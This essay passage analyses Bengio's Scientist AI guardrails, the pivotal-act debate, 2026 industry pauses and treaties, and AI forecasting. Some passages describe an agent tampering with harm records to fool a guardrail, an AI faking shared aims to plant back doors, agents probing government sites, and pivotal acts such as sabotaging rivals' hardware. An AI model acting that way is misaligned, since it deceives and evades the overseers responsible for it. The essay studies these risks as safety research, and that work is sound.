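What an agent does today affects what it sees tomorrow, so its data are not independent draws. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a different rule. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it kept. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, the mayor's guardrail drops the ring-road theory and uses 5%, which is still enough to block the action. If $\alpha$ is 0.005, it keeps the theory and uses 80%.

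They prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's starting weight, the guardrail has at least a $1-\delta$ chance of never underestimating the danger, however long it runs. This holds because the true theory's weight seldom falls far. For example, the chance that it ever falls below a twentieth of its starting value is at most one in 20.

The guarantee can be expensive. If the true theory started with a weight of one in a million and the mayor wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below:

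$$0.05 \times 10^{-6} = 5 \times 10^{-8}$$

The guardrail must then take into account every theory with at least one twenty-millionth of the combined weight. There are so many of these that, for almost any action, at least one will probably predict disaster.

Bengio and colleagues saw this happen in a small experiment. An agent played a slot machine with ten arms for up to 25 turns, learning which arms paid best. The machine exploded if a payout went above a certain limit, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, and the agent seldom died but won little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail blocked very little and the agent often died. Although the theorem is correct, at values in between its guardrail did only about as well as one that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

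The cautious rule does have one advantage against a devious agent that could alter the records of past harm. Until the agent first tampers with the records, two theories fit the data equally well: that the records show real harm, and that they show only what somebody wrote down. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail is very likely to keep both theories. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt.

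All this assumes that the system can calculate the weights exactly. A neural network would only approximate them, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the errors.

### What the 2026 paper changed

In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give the guardrail a different question. It compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer:

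$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold})$$

The guardrail withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a set limit. If the odds of harm are 1:10,000 without the answer and 1:9,000 with it, $\Delta$ is about 0.105, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1 would withhold the answer.

The designers' overall limit has to cover many small increases. If each answer produces an increase of 0.01 and the increases simply add, a limit of 0.69, which lets the odds double, would cover 69 answers. Bengio and colleagues say that designers would have to establish how the increases combine before dividing the limit among answers.

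The paper also covers how likely training is to produce a network whose errors are dangerous, which the 2024 theorems left out. But the new guardrail uses the Predictor's average over theories, and its caution comes from a low limit instead of the most worrying theory. Its safety bound also measures harm by the ideal posterior, while the 2024 theorems bound the real danger. So the two papers together don't prove that a trained network's guardrail keeps real harm below the mayor's threshold.

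The subtraction is a reasonable way to judge an answer, but it also removes the risk from rivals. If a rival company is about to release a dangerous agent, that risk is the same whether the Predictor answers or not, so $\Delta$ is zero. A predictor could meet this standard perfectly and still do nothing to reduce the danger behind the pivotal-act objection.

### A guardrail protects only where somebody installs it

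To affect rivals, the guardrail has to be running on their agents. Take the five developers from the earlier calculation, each with a 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and suppose that a guardrail cuts this to 1%:

| Developers that install the guardrail | Yearly risk of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| One | 35% |
| Three | 21% |
| Four | 14% |
| All five | 5% |

If four of five developers adopt the guardrail, most of the remaining risk comes from the fifth. The guardrail is still much easier to spread than an oracle, because a developer can install it and keep selling agents. Bengio told Wiblin that a predictor could be useful fairly early by improving the monitors that companies already run. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models for this, though they expect the adapted models to be less reliable than a full Scientist AI.

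But a cautious guardrail blocks some useful actions, and it has to be about as capable as the agent it monitors, which makes it expensive to run. Developers who worry least about safety will probably mind these drawbacks most. Bengio also accepted in the interview that somebody who wants AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. So the guardrail is a good reply to premise 3 for rivals willing to be careful. Somebody would have to make the others install it and check that they hadn't switched it off.

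### Could safe benefits make an agreement easier?

Bengio and his colleagues have long accepted that technology alone won't end the race. In 2025, they compared it to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union both risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage. They wrote that, in game-theoretic terms, only global coordination can solve such a problem. They hoped that if people could get many of AI's benefits safely, countries would find it easier to agree on rules against the most dangerous systems.

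This could work, but it depends on the size of the benefits. Suppose two countries each decide whether to build agents. Agents are worth 10 to the country that builds them, but each country that does so creates a risk that costs both of them 6. A country that holds back while the other builds also loses 4 by falling behind. A predictor gives a country that holds back benefits worth 6. One country's results are then:

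| Its choice | The other country holds back | The other country builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, with no predictor | 0 | −10 |
| Hold back and use a predictor | 6 | −4 |
| Build agents | 4 | −2 |

Without a predictor, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building agents whatever the other does, so both build and get −2, although both would have preferred 0. With a predictor, a country that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too, because 6 is more than 4. An agreement to hold back could then last without enforcement. But a country that expects the other to cheat would still build, because −2 is better than −4, so the countries would still need inspections or some other reason to trust each other.

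The numbers are invented, and a government that doubts the danger would use different ones. If it expected its own agents to do harm of only 1, building them while the other government held back would give it 9, and it would have little reason to sign an agreement. The predictor makes agreement easier only if the extra benefit of agents is smaller than the harm a government expects from its own agents. Bengio's hope therefore depends both on the predictor being useful and on governments taking the risk seriously.

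In April 2026, Bengio described to Wiblin what he called the simplest form of treaty. Countries would agree that if they develop advanced AI, they will do it safely, perhaps with Scientist AI. They would promise not to use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily, and they would share its benefits. He wanted the whole world to join eventually but thought a smaller group of countries could start. According to the summary published with the interview, the first members would be democracies.

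The treaty is also meant to restrain whoever wins the race. Bengio told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than humans losing control of AI, partly because he now sees a technical way to prevent loss of control. He doesn't want any single party to decide what to do with AI. A developer that could stop all its rivals would have much of that power, so he has reason to oppose a pivotal act even if the AI behind it is safe.

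Enforcing the treaty would be harder. If a country that hasn't signed starts to build a dangerous agent, the members could offer it a share of the benefits. That might well persuade a government that mainly wants better medicine and a richer economy, but it would appeal less to one that wants military superiority. The members might then need sanctions or force, which that government would probably call domination. Bengio's reply to premise 4 offers a plausible alternative to a pivotal act, but he hasn't shown that governments would sign the treaty or that it would stop those that refused.

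### How much do Bengio and colleagues concede?

Bengio and colleagues write that a safe superintelligent agent "may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system", because treaties can't remove the risk completely. Hostile people might turn a passive AI into such a system, or a state might use an uncontrolled one to threaten others.

This answer concedes that a safe predictor could leave its owner exposed to somebody else's agent, and that the best protection might be another agent. Muehlhauser gave a similar answer in 2012, when he proposed a Friendly AI to deal with the seventh team.

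It doesn't concede the whole objection, however. Bengio and colleagues write "may", and they aren't sure that anybody can build such an agent safely. They are also describing a defence, which might only have to defeat a dangerous AI after it has been built, whereas a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense prevents people from building it.

That difference shrinks if there are many rogue systems. A defender with a 95% chance of defeating each one has a much smaller chance of defeating 20 in a row:

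$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A treaty could help by making such systems rare. Otherwise, the defender's owners would have a strong reason to use it against dangerous projects before they were finished, which would be a pivotal act.

### From an alternative to agents to a way of building them

The 2025 paper mostly presents Scientist AI as an alternative to agents, intended to help scientists, guard other people's agents and support research into safer superintelligence. It mentions in passing that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails, would be a good starting point for anyone who wants stronger guarantees about a general agent. Elsewhere, it mainly treats this conversion as something the owner should prevent. In his talk that April, Bengio said that the path to safe agents starts with non-agentic AI, which he called a building block for safe systems, whether agentic or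 not.

The idea of a safe agent has become central to the programme, though it isn't new. Bengio told Wiblin a year later that an agentic Scientist AI was the next step after the guardrail. He said he could have explained his work better, because he had talked so much about predictors without hidden goals while people were demanding agents.

His method starts with an honest predictor. For each action that an agent might take, the predictor estimates the chance that the action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The answers can then serve as a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. In its simplest form, the agent would choose:

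$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(\text{user's goal and safety goal} \mid a)$$

The mayor's agent might compare two ways of retiming the lights:

| Action | Chance of achieving both goals | Chance of breaking the safety goal |
|---|---|---|
| Retime every light overnight | 80% | 10% |
| Retime one district a week | 60% | 0.5% |

The formula picks the first action because its better chance of success makes up for the extra danger. A guardrail with a 2% threshold would block that action, and the agent would instead retime one district a week. The agent therefore needs a separate limit on harm as well as an honest predictor. The agent also searches for the plan with the highest score, so it is likely to find plans that the predictor overrates.

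Bengio's best argument for this route is that a predictor without goals could help to design the agent and would have no reason to hide a back door in its code. An AI that was only pretending to share its developers' aims might do so, which is why he asked AI companies not to let an AI they can't trust design its successors. If this works, it is an advantage over asking today's agents to solve alignment, though somebody still has to show that the finished agent is safe.

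### Do the guarantees carry over to the agent?

Bengio told Wiblin that the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety could be reused for an agent if developers trained the Predictor in a modified way. The paper he promised in that interview, on the non-agentic version, came out in July. Its guarantees don't cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues list safety cases for such agents as future work. LawZero's research page doesn't list a paper on the agent, but it also omits the July paper, so this is only weak evidence that none has appeared.

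Part of the guarantee could carry over to an agent built on the Predictor. The July paper puts any agency in separate code that people can inspect. This code may choose actions for their consequences, because the ban on rewarding consequences applies only to training. If developers add such code and leave the Predictor unchanged, they have as much reason as before to think that the Predictor has no hidden goals. But the complete agent does have a goal, and that goal could be bad even if the Predictor's estimates are honest.

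The modified training is harder to assess without the details. If developers reward the system for what its actions achieve in the real world, they break the rule that supports the original argument. They could instead train a second network to find actions that the Predictor rates highly. This might keep the Predictor free of goals, but it would also train the second network to find actions that the Predictor overrates.

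The safety argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data to produce a harmful result, and an agent affects the data. Bengio and colleagues point out that training gives the Predictor no reward for manipulating future data, because each run uses a fixed dataset. An agent with a goal might have a reason to manipulate it, since the agent decides which experiences to have and therefore what the next dataset contains. The July guarantee also covers only a single Predictor, and it is still an open question whether it holds when several interact. A defender facing rogue systems around the world would probably need many copies.

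The largest gap is in what happens when the guardrail blocks an answer or action. A system that answers questions can withhold the answer, but an agent needs a cautious action to fall back on, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The mayor's agent can leave the lights as they are. For an agent defending people against a rogue superintelligence, doing nothing may be the most dangerous option, and every effective response may carry a serious risk of harm. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the kind of agent that the 2025 paper says humanity may need.

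## Could many institutions do together what no single developer could do safely?

Bengio's treaty would need many governments to act together. The AI researcher Andrew Critch made a broader case for collective action in two posts in 2022. He agreed that one company's safe AI doesn't protect anyone from other people's dangerous ones, and that relying on a single AI to stop them all would be dangerous. But he disputed premise 4, that stopping rivals takes a pivotal act, because he didn't think one actor had to stop them alone.

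### The harm in planning a pivotal act

In his first post, Critch examined an argument he had heard from dozens of people. The argument assumes that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. It concludes that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

Critch accepted both assumptions but wanted to replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". The change matters because people outside the group can act too. A company on its way to AGI will probably produce other surprising results first. It can show them to influential outsiders who hadn't thought such things possible, and those outsiders can help bring in rules for everyone.

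He also thought that planning a pivotal act could do harm years before anyone could carry it out. Suppose a developer plans to shut down all its competitors by hacking, sabotage, propaganda or threats. It has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will be reluctant to work with them. As the team grows, its members know each other less well and start to suspect that some colleagues will abandon the plan. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. People who leave the company tell others about the plan. Rivals begin to fear for their property and even their lives, and they take more risks to build powerful AI first.

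Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, added that the company's own chief executive would have reason to worry, because employees willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also walk out with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against their employer.

Critch could not test these predictions on a real developer, because none of the successful ones seemed to be planning a pivotal act alone, which relieved him. But if he is right about the fear of rivals, it could do a lot of damage. In the earlier example of five developers, a small rise in the risk taken by the other four cancelled the benefit of one developer's switch to an oracle.

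Developers also race when they have no plan for a pivotal act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues for slowing down but still writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A developer that gives up on pivotal acts removes only one of several reasons for its rivals to hurry.

### Outcomes, acts and processes

Critch did not object to changing humanity's course, which he called a pivotal outcome. A pivotal act achieves that outcome through a single person, institution or AI, while a pivotal process achieves it through many.

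Critch's example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is far more secure and a network of devices can send out electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI agent. One company imposing this system on the world would be a pivotal act, whereas several states and companies separately designing, building and installing the devices in their own territories would be a pivotal process. Critch asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the system would be enough.

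He agreed with Yudkowsky that there are no pivotal weak acts, but he drew a different conclusion. If any AI that could stop everyone else is unsafe, he argued, nobody should encourage a single actor to try. He didn't predict that a process would succeed, but he thought it would be safer because it can happen piece by piece, and easier because it wouldn't alarm everybody else or require a staff of people who think like villains.

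Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He called the operators a global dictatorship. He said he had chosen his own example, "burn all GPUs," to be frank about how frightening these things are, and that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening mainly because it was vague.

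This is a good criticism of the immune system, because anything that can find a rogue AI on any computer has to watch nearly all computers, whoever owns them. The criticism is less persuasive against the idea of a process. States already police their own territories without forming a world dictatorship, and a country that disabled a data centre on its own territory wouldn't be attacking anybody else. But Critch didn't explain what would happen to a country that refused to take part.

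Another commenter, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, asked how often the system would be wrong. If it checked ten million computers a day and mistook a harmless one for a rogue AI once in a million checks, it would disable ten harmless computers every day. Its operators could make it more cautious, but then it would miss more rogue AIs. If one company owned all the emitters, other countries might treat each mistake as an act of war.

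### Do small improvements add up?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argued that safe AI systems can reduce the danger from unsafe ones in several ways, none of which has to be decisive. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be, and use up "free energy", his term for the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Examples probably include unpatched software and unnoticed profitable investments.

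The five developers, each with a 10% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, show how far this could go. The size of each improvement is invented:

| Situation | Yearly risk of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Five developers build agents | 41% |
| Alignment research halves the risk from each | 23% |
| A demonstration also persuades two developers to stop | 14% |
| With fewer opportunities to exploit, the risk from each of the other three halves again | 7% |

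The risk has fallen by more than four-fifths without any single step that Arbital would call pivotal. But if it then stays at 7% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is:

$$1 - 0.975^{30} \approx 0.53$$

The exponent is 30 because three developers each take a 2.5% risk ten times. So small improvements can gain a lot of time, but they have to continue, and people who think in terms of pivotal acts want a point after which the danger is over.

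Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended the concept of pivotal acts in the comments on Critch's post. He was happy for people to look for pivotal processes but didn't want them to rule out acts in advance. He expected that something fairly sudden and local would be necessary, even if it was much less extreme than melting the world's GPUs. He also worried that plans with many actors and stages would be harder to check for mistakes, and that committees would slow down projects that might have worked.

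He distinguished two meanings of "safer". In early 2020, American regulators blocked many COVID-19 tests. This was safer in the sense that a faulty test couldn't hurt anyone, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a developer that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may be more likely overall.

Bensinger's doubts, like Yudkowsky's, are mainly about time. Bensinger expected that once somebody works out how to build AGI, an AGI will destroy the world within a few years unless an act or process to prevent this is complete by then. He thought careful projects would already be slower than careless ones, so adding any unnecessary step to their work would be close to suicidal. Yudkowsky thought there would be two years at most. Few treaties have gone from a first draft to working inspections within two years.

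Later in the discussion, Bensinger estimated that if humanity saves itself, there is a roughly 2–5% chance that it will do so through a process. A commenter on the other side gave about the same figure for a planned pivotal act. Both figures are intuitions, and the two men disagreed about how abruptly AI will become dangerous. Elsewhere, a critic of the pivotal-act concept compared AI with a nuclear power station. A heroic team of firefighters may occasionally save one, but most of its safety comes from many layers of ordinary protection.

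Bensinger's concern about complicated plans depends on whether they need everybody. Suppose five institutions each have an 80% chance of doing their part. If all five parts are necessary, the chance of success is only:

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

If any three are enough, the chance is 94%. Most of Christiano's improvements likewise don't need everyone to succeed. Alignment research, for example, still helps if two laboratories contribute nothing. But if even one developer ignores a ban on dangerous agents, that may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

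Christiano was not especially hopeful about bans. He wrote that agreeing not to build powerful AI takes a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were obvious. In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the pandemic made him more pessimistic. He still thought ordinary political influence was much more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thought humanity was to survive. He pointed out that an AI company powerful enough to restrict everybody's computers could also dictate a new world order, so governments would see it as a threat to their existence and would probably react strongly.

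### What a predictor could contribute

A commenter on Critch's first post described a trade-off in which people with less technical ability need more political ability, and vice versa. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no new technology, but a realistic plan needs some of both. A predictor can't carry out any part of a plan, so its owner needs a great deal of political ability.

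An oracle faces easier questions in a process shared by many institutions than in a single pivotal act. Ruthless plans are much less likely to rank highest when the goal is modest, such as getting one developer to publish its safety tests, and a process consists largely of such goals. A regulator might ask how likely a particular model is to deceive its evaluators, and negotiators might ask which of their own inspection schemes is most likely to find a hidden data centre. There is less reason for a guardrail to block the answers to these questions.

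A predictor could help with some of Christiano's improvements too. Besides ranking methods for alignment research, it could help a security team predict which flaws attackers will probably find first. But it could only describe how an agent would misbehave, and some officials may not be convinced until they see a real agent do it.

Several institutions could each run a predictor and compare the results. That would make it harder for one owner to slant the questions, although predictors trained on the same data would share many mistakes. This approach depends on institutions that want to slow down and can make others do the same.

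### What AI companies did in 2026

Companies and governments took several steps in 2026 that could belong to such a process. They bound few people, and mostly for a short time:

| Step | Who was bound | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nobody | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's pause, August | OpenAI, for one kind of training | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's pause, September | OpenAI, for its most capable models | Until it was confident in its new safeguards |
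| US–China dialogue, from September | Two governments, to talk and to report incidents | As long as both wish |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies, voluntarily | As long as each wishes |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Anthropic, for one large training run | At least six weeks |

In a 2026 letter, AI staff asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier of AI. They wrote that the world lacks such tools and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A later version, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171, including OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, and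 the letter doesn't commit anyone to doing so.

By August, the frontier had become unusually quiet. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted, however, that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

OpenAI's pauses were its own decisions. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), reported the broader pause in September. These pauses are evidence that a leading developer will sometimes stop work when its own systems misbehave, but not that it will stop because another developer's systems might.

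OpenAI and its rivals kept releasing models. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon, both out by late November. The companies may have trained them months earlier, so the releases are weak evidence of what anyone was training that autumn. But there is no sign that any step in the table stopped a developer who hadn't agreed to it.

The White House accord had the most corporate signatories. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). President Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could also keep every promise in the accord without slowing down, because auditors check how carefully it works but don't limit its speed.

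### Anthropic's six weeks

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. That makes the delay a slightly better example of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses.

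Anthropic still continued smaller experiments, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and it may extend the delay if its safety work isn't good enough by January. It is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model to make the next generation more capable.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, though he thinks his model underestimates it a little. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking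 over that research.

Amodei also wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, that would produce a delay of about two months. These figures are very uncertain, but even if they are five times too low, the six-week delay would gain only about two weeks.

One practice that did spread was admitting "embedded evaluators", outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees and can check what the company is doing. Anthropic committed to this in September, and Amodei writes that the White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. OpenAI had also proposed measuring progress at the frontier by how well a model predicts text, so that companies could tell whether they were slowing down.

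This is fairly close to what Critch described. A precaution spread from one company to at least one competitor in about three months, and nobody had to threaten anyone. But bringing in evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a lead, and the companies that care least about safety have the least reason to invite them in.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei doesn't expect voluntary measures to be enough, because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. Muehlhauser raised the same problem 14 years earlier with his example of the seventh team. Amodei proposes a law that would let American regulators block training runs as well as releases. If Congress passed it, the law could restrain every developer in the United States without a pivotal act, but developers elsewhere could still continue.

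### Washington and Beijing

Most of those developers are in the US and China. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected outcomes including an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release.

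The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum guardrails, though that phrase is very vague.

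An incident channel could still be valuable, because a quick call might prevent a war if one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's infrastructure. But the channel wouldn't prevent anyone from building the agents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

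Chinese developers might slow down even without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind the American frontier, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They train their models on answers from American models, buy data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and adopt techniques that others have already shown to work. If American companies slowed down or kept new models private for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might not need an agreement with China in order to regulate its own companies.

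This helps a process, because some developers outside it depend on those inside. But the evidence behind the estimates is thin, and a developer with less to copy still makes progress. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. No estimate of the American lead is nearly that long, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

### MIRI's call for an international halt

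MIRI, where Yudkowsky developed the objection, has itself turned to governments. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international ban on building superintelligence. That November, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, prohibit the most dangerous research and track AI chips. Lifland, who calls the draft "Plan S", mentions it as one deal governments could try to negotiate.

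The MIRI researchers believed this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they acknowledged that the political will didn't exist.

Those two statements are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim in *AGI Ruin* that people can't stop their rivals unaided. According to the draft treaty, the leading governments could do it now but lack the will. If that is right, premise 4 is false as a claim about what is possible, though it may still be a good forecast. MIRI can ask for a treaty it doesn't expect to get, because every alternative looks worse.

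A halt would also have to deal with the countries that Yudkowsky asked Critch about. Yudkowsky's own answer, in *Time* magazine in 2023, was that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. Critch would probably count such a halt as a process if several states enforced it together, but it could be just as frightening as many pivotal acts. Ordinary armies would supply the force, so no AI would have to be powerful enough to do so, and this is the difference that matters for premise 5.

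Unless it made an exception, the draft treaty would ban a frontier-scale version of Bengio's Scientist AI. Its limit on the size of training runs applies to predictors as well as agents, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can tell whether a system has goals.

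## Could trusted AI forecasts lead governments to restrain developers?

MIRI's researchers think the leading governments could halt dangerous AI development but lack the will. A predictor might help create that will without building or sabotaging anything. Its owner would ask it how likely a catastrophe is, governments would believe the answer, and they would use ordinary laws and treaties to stop anyone building dangerous agents. If this worked, premise 3 of the objection (a passive system does not stop rivals) would matter much less.

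For a forecast to lead governments to restrain developers, it has to be accurate, and officials have to be able to tell that it is. They then have to change their minds and act, and their actions have to bind rival developers, including those abroad.

### From 5% to 22.5%

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe in the next year, and a predictor puts it at 40%. He gives the predictor even odds of being right. If it's wrong, he sees no reason to change his own estimate. His new estimate is:

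$$0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.225$$

The official then tells his minister, who also started at 5% and gives him even odds of being right. The minister moves to 13.75%. If a committee of legislators hears only from the minister and treats him the same way, it moves to about 9.4%. Each retelling halves the distance from 5%, so the committee moves by an eighth of the original 35 points. An oracle has an advantage here because the minister and the legislators can each ask it directly. Everyone who gives it even odds then moves to 22.5%.

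New beliefs don't restrain a developer until they change what the government does. Take the five developers from earlier, whose combined risk was 41% a year, so that the predictor is about right. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a law that stops the three developers in the official's own country, and the forecast raises this to 30%. The law would cut the yearly risk from 41% to 19%. On average, the forecast therefore reduces the risk by:

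$$(0.30 - 0.10) \times (0.41 - 0.19) \approx 0.04$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how much of a forecast's effect can be lost before it reaches a rival developer. A warning 35 points above the official's own estimate lowered the risk by about four points. That is less than the seven points gained when one developer switched to a safe oracle. A more accurate predictor wouldn't help, because this one is already right. An agreement that stopped all five developers would roughly double the benefit, even if it were no more likely to pass than the law.

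### How good are AI forecasters?

AI systems have become very good at ordinary forecasting. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the forecasting site Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system.

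ForecastBench continually tests AI forecasters against "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from this group. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets. Such questions test judgement better than questions such as what the next value in a series of economic data will be.

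The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters.

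Another problem, raised in a forum post by Dominus (2026), is that ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price for each market question. By August it had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough results to judge had scored worse than the price they were given. None reliably beat it, including the superforecasters. So some of the accuracy on these questions comes from the market, and there is no well-tested market price for the risk that the world will end.

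AI forecasts are also cheap. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An official could ask an AI a hundred follow-up questions in a day. Governments have already begun to buy such forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, another startup, has worked for the British government.

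### Why a good record says little about a catastrophe

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and most of its questions are about events similar to past ones. A forecaster can do very well on such questions and still be badly wrong about something that has never happened.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and one of them asks about a global catastrophe that really has a 40% chance of happening. A predictor gives the right probability for all the others but says 5% for this one. If the benchmark penalises squared errors, its average penalty rises by:

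$$\frac{(0.40 - 0.05)^2}{1{,}000} \approx 0.00012$$

Nobody reading the leaderboard would notice a difference that small, although the predictor has made an eightfold mistake on the question that matters most.

Human forecasters' track records don't settle the matter either. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, which included 169 superforecasters and subject experts, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so an official would have no reason to prefer either group based on its record.

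Forecasters have a particularly poor record on AI itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the best people and the best AI systems have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Problems that year. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes, in September. Some experts think a single mistake affected many related questions. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly doesn't work for AI.

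Officials also need to know how much a law would reduce the danger, which is harder to estimate than the danger itself. About a year before the post, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts that Astral Codex Ten consulted thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute's researchers are now testing the systems on Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a law.

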